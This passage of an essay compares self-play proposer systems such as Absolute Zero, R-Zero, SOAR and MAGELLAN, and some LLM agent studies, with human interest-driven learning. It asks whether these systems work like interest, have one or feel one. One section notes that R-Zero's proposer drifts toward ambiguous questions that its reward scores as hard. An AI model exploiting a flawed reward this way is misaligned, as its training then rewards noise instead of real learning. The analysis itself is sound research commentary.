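But those players also seemed to respond to learning progress, and nothing in Absolute Zero or R-Zero corresponds to that. The objection weakens the likeness but doesn't remove it, because the two systems still reproduce one part of human interest.

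SOAR and the coding version of *CompassPlay* supply the missing part by using problems from outside the loop, which makes them less autotelic. Similarly, a student who studies algebra only to raise her exam score may track her progress carefully, but she is less autotelic than a student who enjoys working on equations.

### Interest in what another model can learn

In R-Zero and SOAR, the proposer never trains on its own problems, and its reward depends on what a separate solver does with them. Both proposers are closer to a teacher or puzzle-setter than to someone who takes up a challenge.

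Separating the proposer from the solver rules out the usual autotelic pattern, in which a learner pursues the goals it sets. The proposer could still have an interest, since teachers can have a real interest in what their pupils are ready to learn. Sundaram and colleagues conclude from SOAR that the ability to teach can develop separately from the ability to solve.

Whether R-Zero pursues its own goals depends on what counts as the learner. It does if the learner is the whole system, including both proposer and solver, much as Colas and colleagues argue for Agent57 and its selection mechanism. But by the same reasoning, a school would pursue its own goals if its teachers set exercises at the right level for its pupils, even if no pupil cared about them. Absolute Zero mostly avoids this difficulty because one model both proposes and solves the problems.

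### When the reward is gone

A proposer's reward stops when training ends, so its behaviour afterwards is a better test of whether the model has acquired an interest than its behaviour during training. Similarly, a person who was interested in chess only for the prize money would probably lose interest when the prizes stopped.

After training SOAR's proposers, Sundaram and colleagues sampled 128 questions from them and used these to train fresh solvers alongside the hard problems. On MATH and HARP, these solvers did about as well as those trained on the questions saved during SOAR's own training. Questions from an untrained proposer sometimes worked equally well, but less reliably. On OlympiadBench, which the proposers had not trained for, the trained and untrained proposers differed less.

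The trained preference therefore lasts without the reward. But the proposer writes questions only because the prompt asks for them, and the prompt contains no information about the solver. If the solver mastered every kind of question the proposer tended to write, the proposer would go on writing the same kinds, which makes its preference more like a habit than an interest. The same is true of R-Zero's proposer while its weights are frozen.

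A more direct test would let a model choose what to practise. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, comparing five language models that had not been trained as proposers with 175 people. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions, tried a recipe and learned whether it worked. Each potion required two or four ingredients in the right order. A surprise test at the end covered all six. People got no extra payment for learning the recipes.

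People divided their turns almost evenly among the six potions, with an average choice entropy of 1.67, compared with 1.79 for a perfectly even split. They succeeded on 40% of turns and got 64% on the final test. Most of the models kept returning to the same goal. In a version of the game that replaced potions with acrobatic moves, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time. It succeeded on 95% of turns but got only 25% on the final test, because it had hardly practised any other goal.

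Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the human pattern. It rotated through the potions more often than the other models and got nearly every recipe right on the final test. Telling models to act like the students in the original experiment had little effect.

GPT-5's behaviour is the opposite of what a learnability reward encourages, since the proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right. Testing a model on the potion game before and after proposer training would therefore show whether the training gives it a broader preference for things it hasn't learned yet. The game would have to include a potion whose recipe changed at random, because a model that avoids mastered recipes might still be unable to tell a learnable one from noise. It should also give the model enough turns to master some recipes, so that researchers can see whether it then moves on.

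### Agents that had no reward to begin with

Cloos and colleagues found much more variety than Molinaro and colleagues did. They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. A program told each agent to begin and then to continue whenever it stopped. The agents ran for 30 hours and kept notes between hourly sessions. They built towers, bowled with the rock and tested how objects moved. One agent surrounded a structure with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground.

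The agents also learned from their activities, although their weights didn't change. When Cloos and colleagues asked them to build as many five-block towers as they could in an hour, eight of the 13 built more than two towers, compared with two of 13 new agents. One agent averaged six towers with its notes intact, but only two when the researchers erased from them a technique for making more blocks.

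These agents fit the question about life beyond training better than any of the five systems in the table, because they chose activities without being rewarded for it. But in the main runs, Cloos and colleagues gave them a file that described them as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning, so their interest may have come partly from the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the agents chose activities by how much they were learning. One agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, choosing a new subject each time. This looks like a lasting interest and a preference for novelty. But the agent never learned to jump onto the island's platforms, a skill that the other 12 agents recorded.

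The difference from the potion game may arise because Cloos and colleagues used a newer model, a prompt that encouraged curiosity and a world with far more to do. The choice of model probably matters, since agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only about a fifth as high on the study's measures of play. Molinaro and colleagues' results from 2025 models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones.

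### What drift says about the analogy

R-Zero's reward for ambiguous questions resembles the noisy-television problem, a known fault of artificial curiosity in which an agent is drawn to unpredictable noise. Noise can hold people's attention too, so a proposer can drift toward it and still resemble other curious learners. The drift suggests that the proposer's reward, like theirs, is a poor measure of learning.

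Such a proposer only partly resembles an interest-driven learner. A person who noticed that a question had two readings would probably stop treating it as a hard problem and ask which reading was meant. R-Zero's reward gives the proposer no incentive to distinguish ambiguous questions from hard ones.

Repetition is harder to reconcile with interest. When Sundaram and colleagues trained a proposer with Absolute Zero's reward, the proposer's questions became much less varied. Some people do spend years on one kind of puzzle, but Poli and colleagues found that novelty attracts both children and adults, and a learnability reward has no term for novelty. R-Zero's repetition penalty is a weak substitute.

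### Whether a small benefit matters

The gain from training Absolute Zero's proposer was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence about whether the proposer works like interest, because an interest doesn't have to be useful. For example, a child may learn the names of a hundred dinosaurs without doing any better at school.

The result does matter indirectly, because if training hardly changes which problems the proposer writes, most of the apparent interest must come from the prompt and the human text the model first trained on. But the solver's score is a poor measure of how much the problems changed, since a trained proposer could write very different problems that are no more useful, or slightly different ones that help a great deal. R-Zero's larger gain, for example, could come from a proposer that had learned only to avoid easy and repetitive questions.

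### Working like interest, having an interest and feeling it

The claim that a proposer is interested in its problems can mean three things. *Functional interest* means the system directs practice the way interest does. *Possessed interest* means the trained model itself has a lasting preference that guides its choices. *Felt interest* means the model experiences something, such as enjoyment or absorption.

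Most of the evidence concerns functional interest. Proposers write new goals, and their rewards move them away from problems that the solver has mastered. They also share one of curiosity's faults. The likeness is only partial because most proposers do not take progress into account. However, experiments on rewards and proposals can test the likeness directly.

There is much less evidence for possessed interest. SOAR's trained proposer keeps its preference for useful questions but acts on it only when a prompt asks for questions. In Absolute Zero, the training program calculates the solve rate after the model writes a problem, and the next prompt includes earlier problems but not their rewards. Much of what looks like interest is therefore in the training program rather than the model. MAGELLAN comes closer to possessed interest because a version of the agent's own language model estimates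 the agent's chance of success before it attempts a goal, but a fixed formula still turns these estimates into choices.

None of this evidence shows that the models feel anything. A reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and a high reward is no more evidence of pleasure than a high exam mark is evidence that the student enjoyed the exam. A model's own words don't settle the matter either. One of the island agents decided to walk through a field of scattered blocks before the hourly reset, and gave as its reason "I want to feel it now". A model that has learned from human writing could produce this sentence whether or not it felt anything. Cloos and colleagues therefore limit their claim to behaviour and leave open whether the agents experience enjoyment, absorption or fun.

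### Which system is closest?

Proposers are the strongest of these systems at inventing goals. Absolute Zero and R-Zero write their own tasks instead of choosing from a fixed list as MAGELLAN does, and they cover a wider range of tasks than Minimo. Among the proposers, Absolute Zero is the best candidate for an autotelic learner because it attempts the problems it sets and its reward doesn't depend on an outside target.

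MAGELLAN is closer to an interest-driven learner in how it chooses goals. It tracks its own progress, returns to skills it is losing and gives no credit to goals that stay impossible. If interest is mainly about what a learner is drawn to, this way of choosing goals matters more than the ability to write new problems. SOAR also measures progress, but it measures another model's progress on problems that researchers selected.

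Such a proposer is therefore the closest analogue yet in open-ended goal invention, but not in interest as a whole. PowerPlay had already combined invented tasks with measured improvement in 2011, although only on small problems. The island agents may be closer in how they behave without a reward, but they started with a description of themselves as curious, and nobody has shown that they choose activities based on their progress.

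A system that wrote problems as Absolute Zero does and chose among them using MAGELLAN's estimates of learning progress would have a stronger claim to being the closest analogue than either. It would need to predict progress on problems unlike any it had practised. MAGELLAN did this fairly well for new kinds of goal, but those goals came from a small text world, where a new instruction usually resembles an old one. Programs that look alike can differ much more in what a model learns from them, as the counting and squaring problems do.
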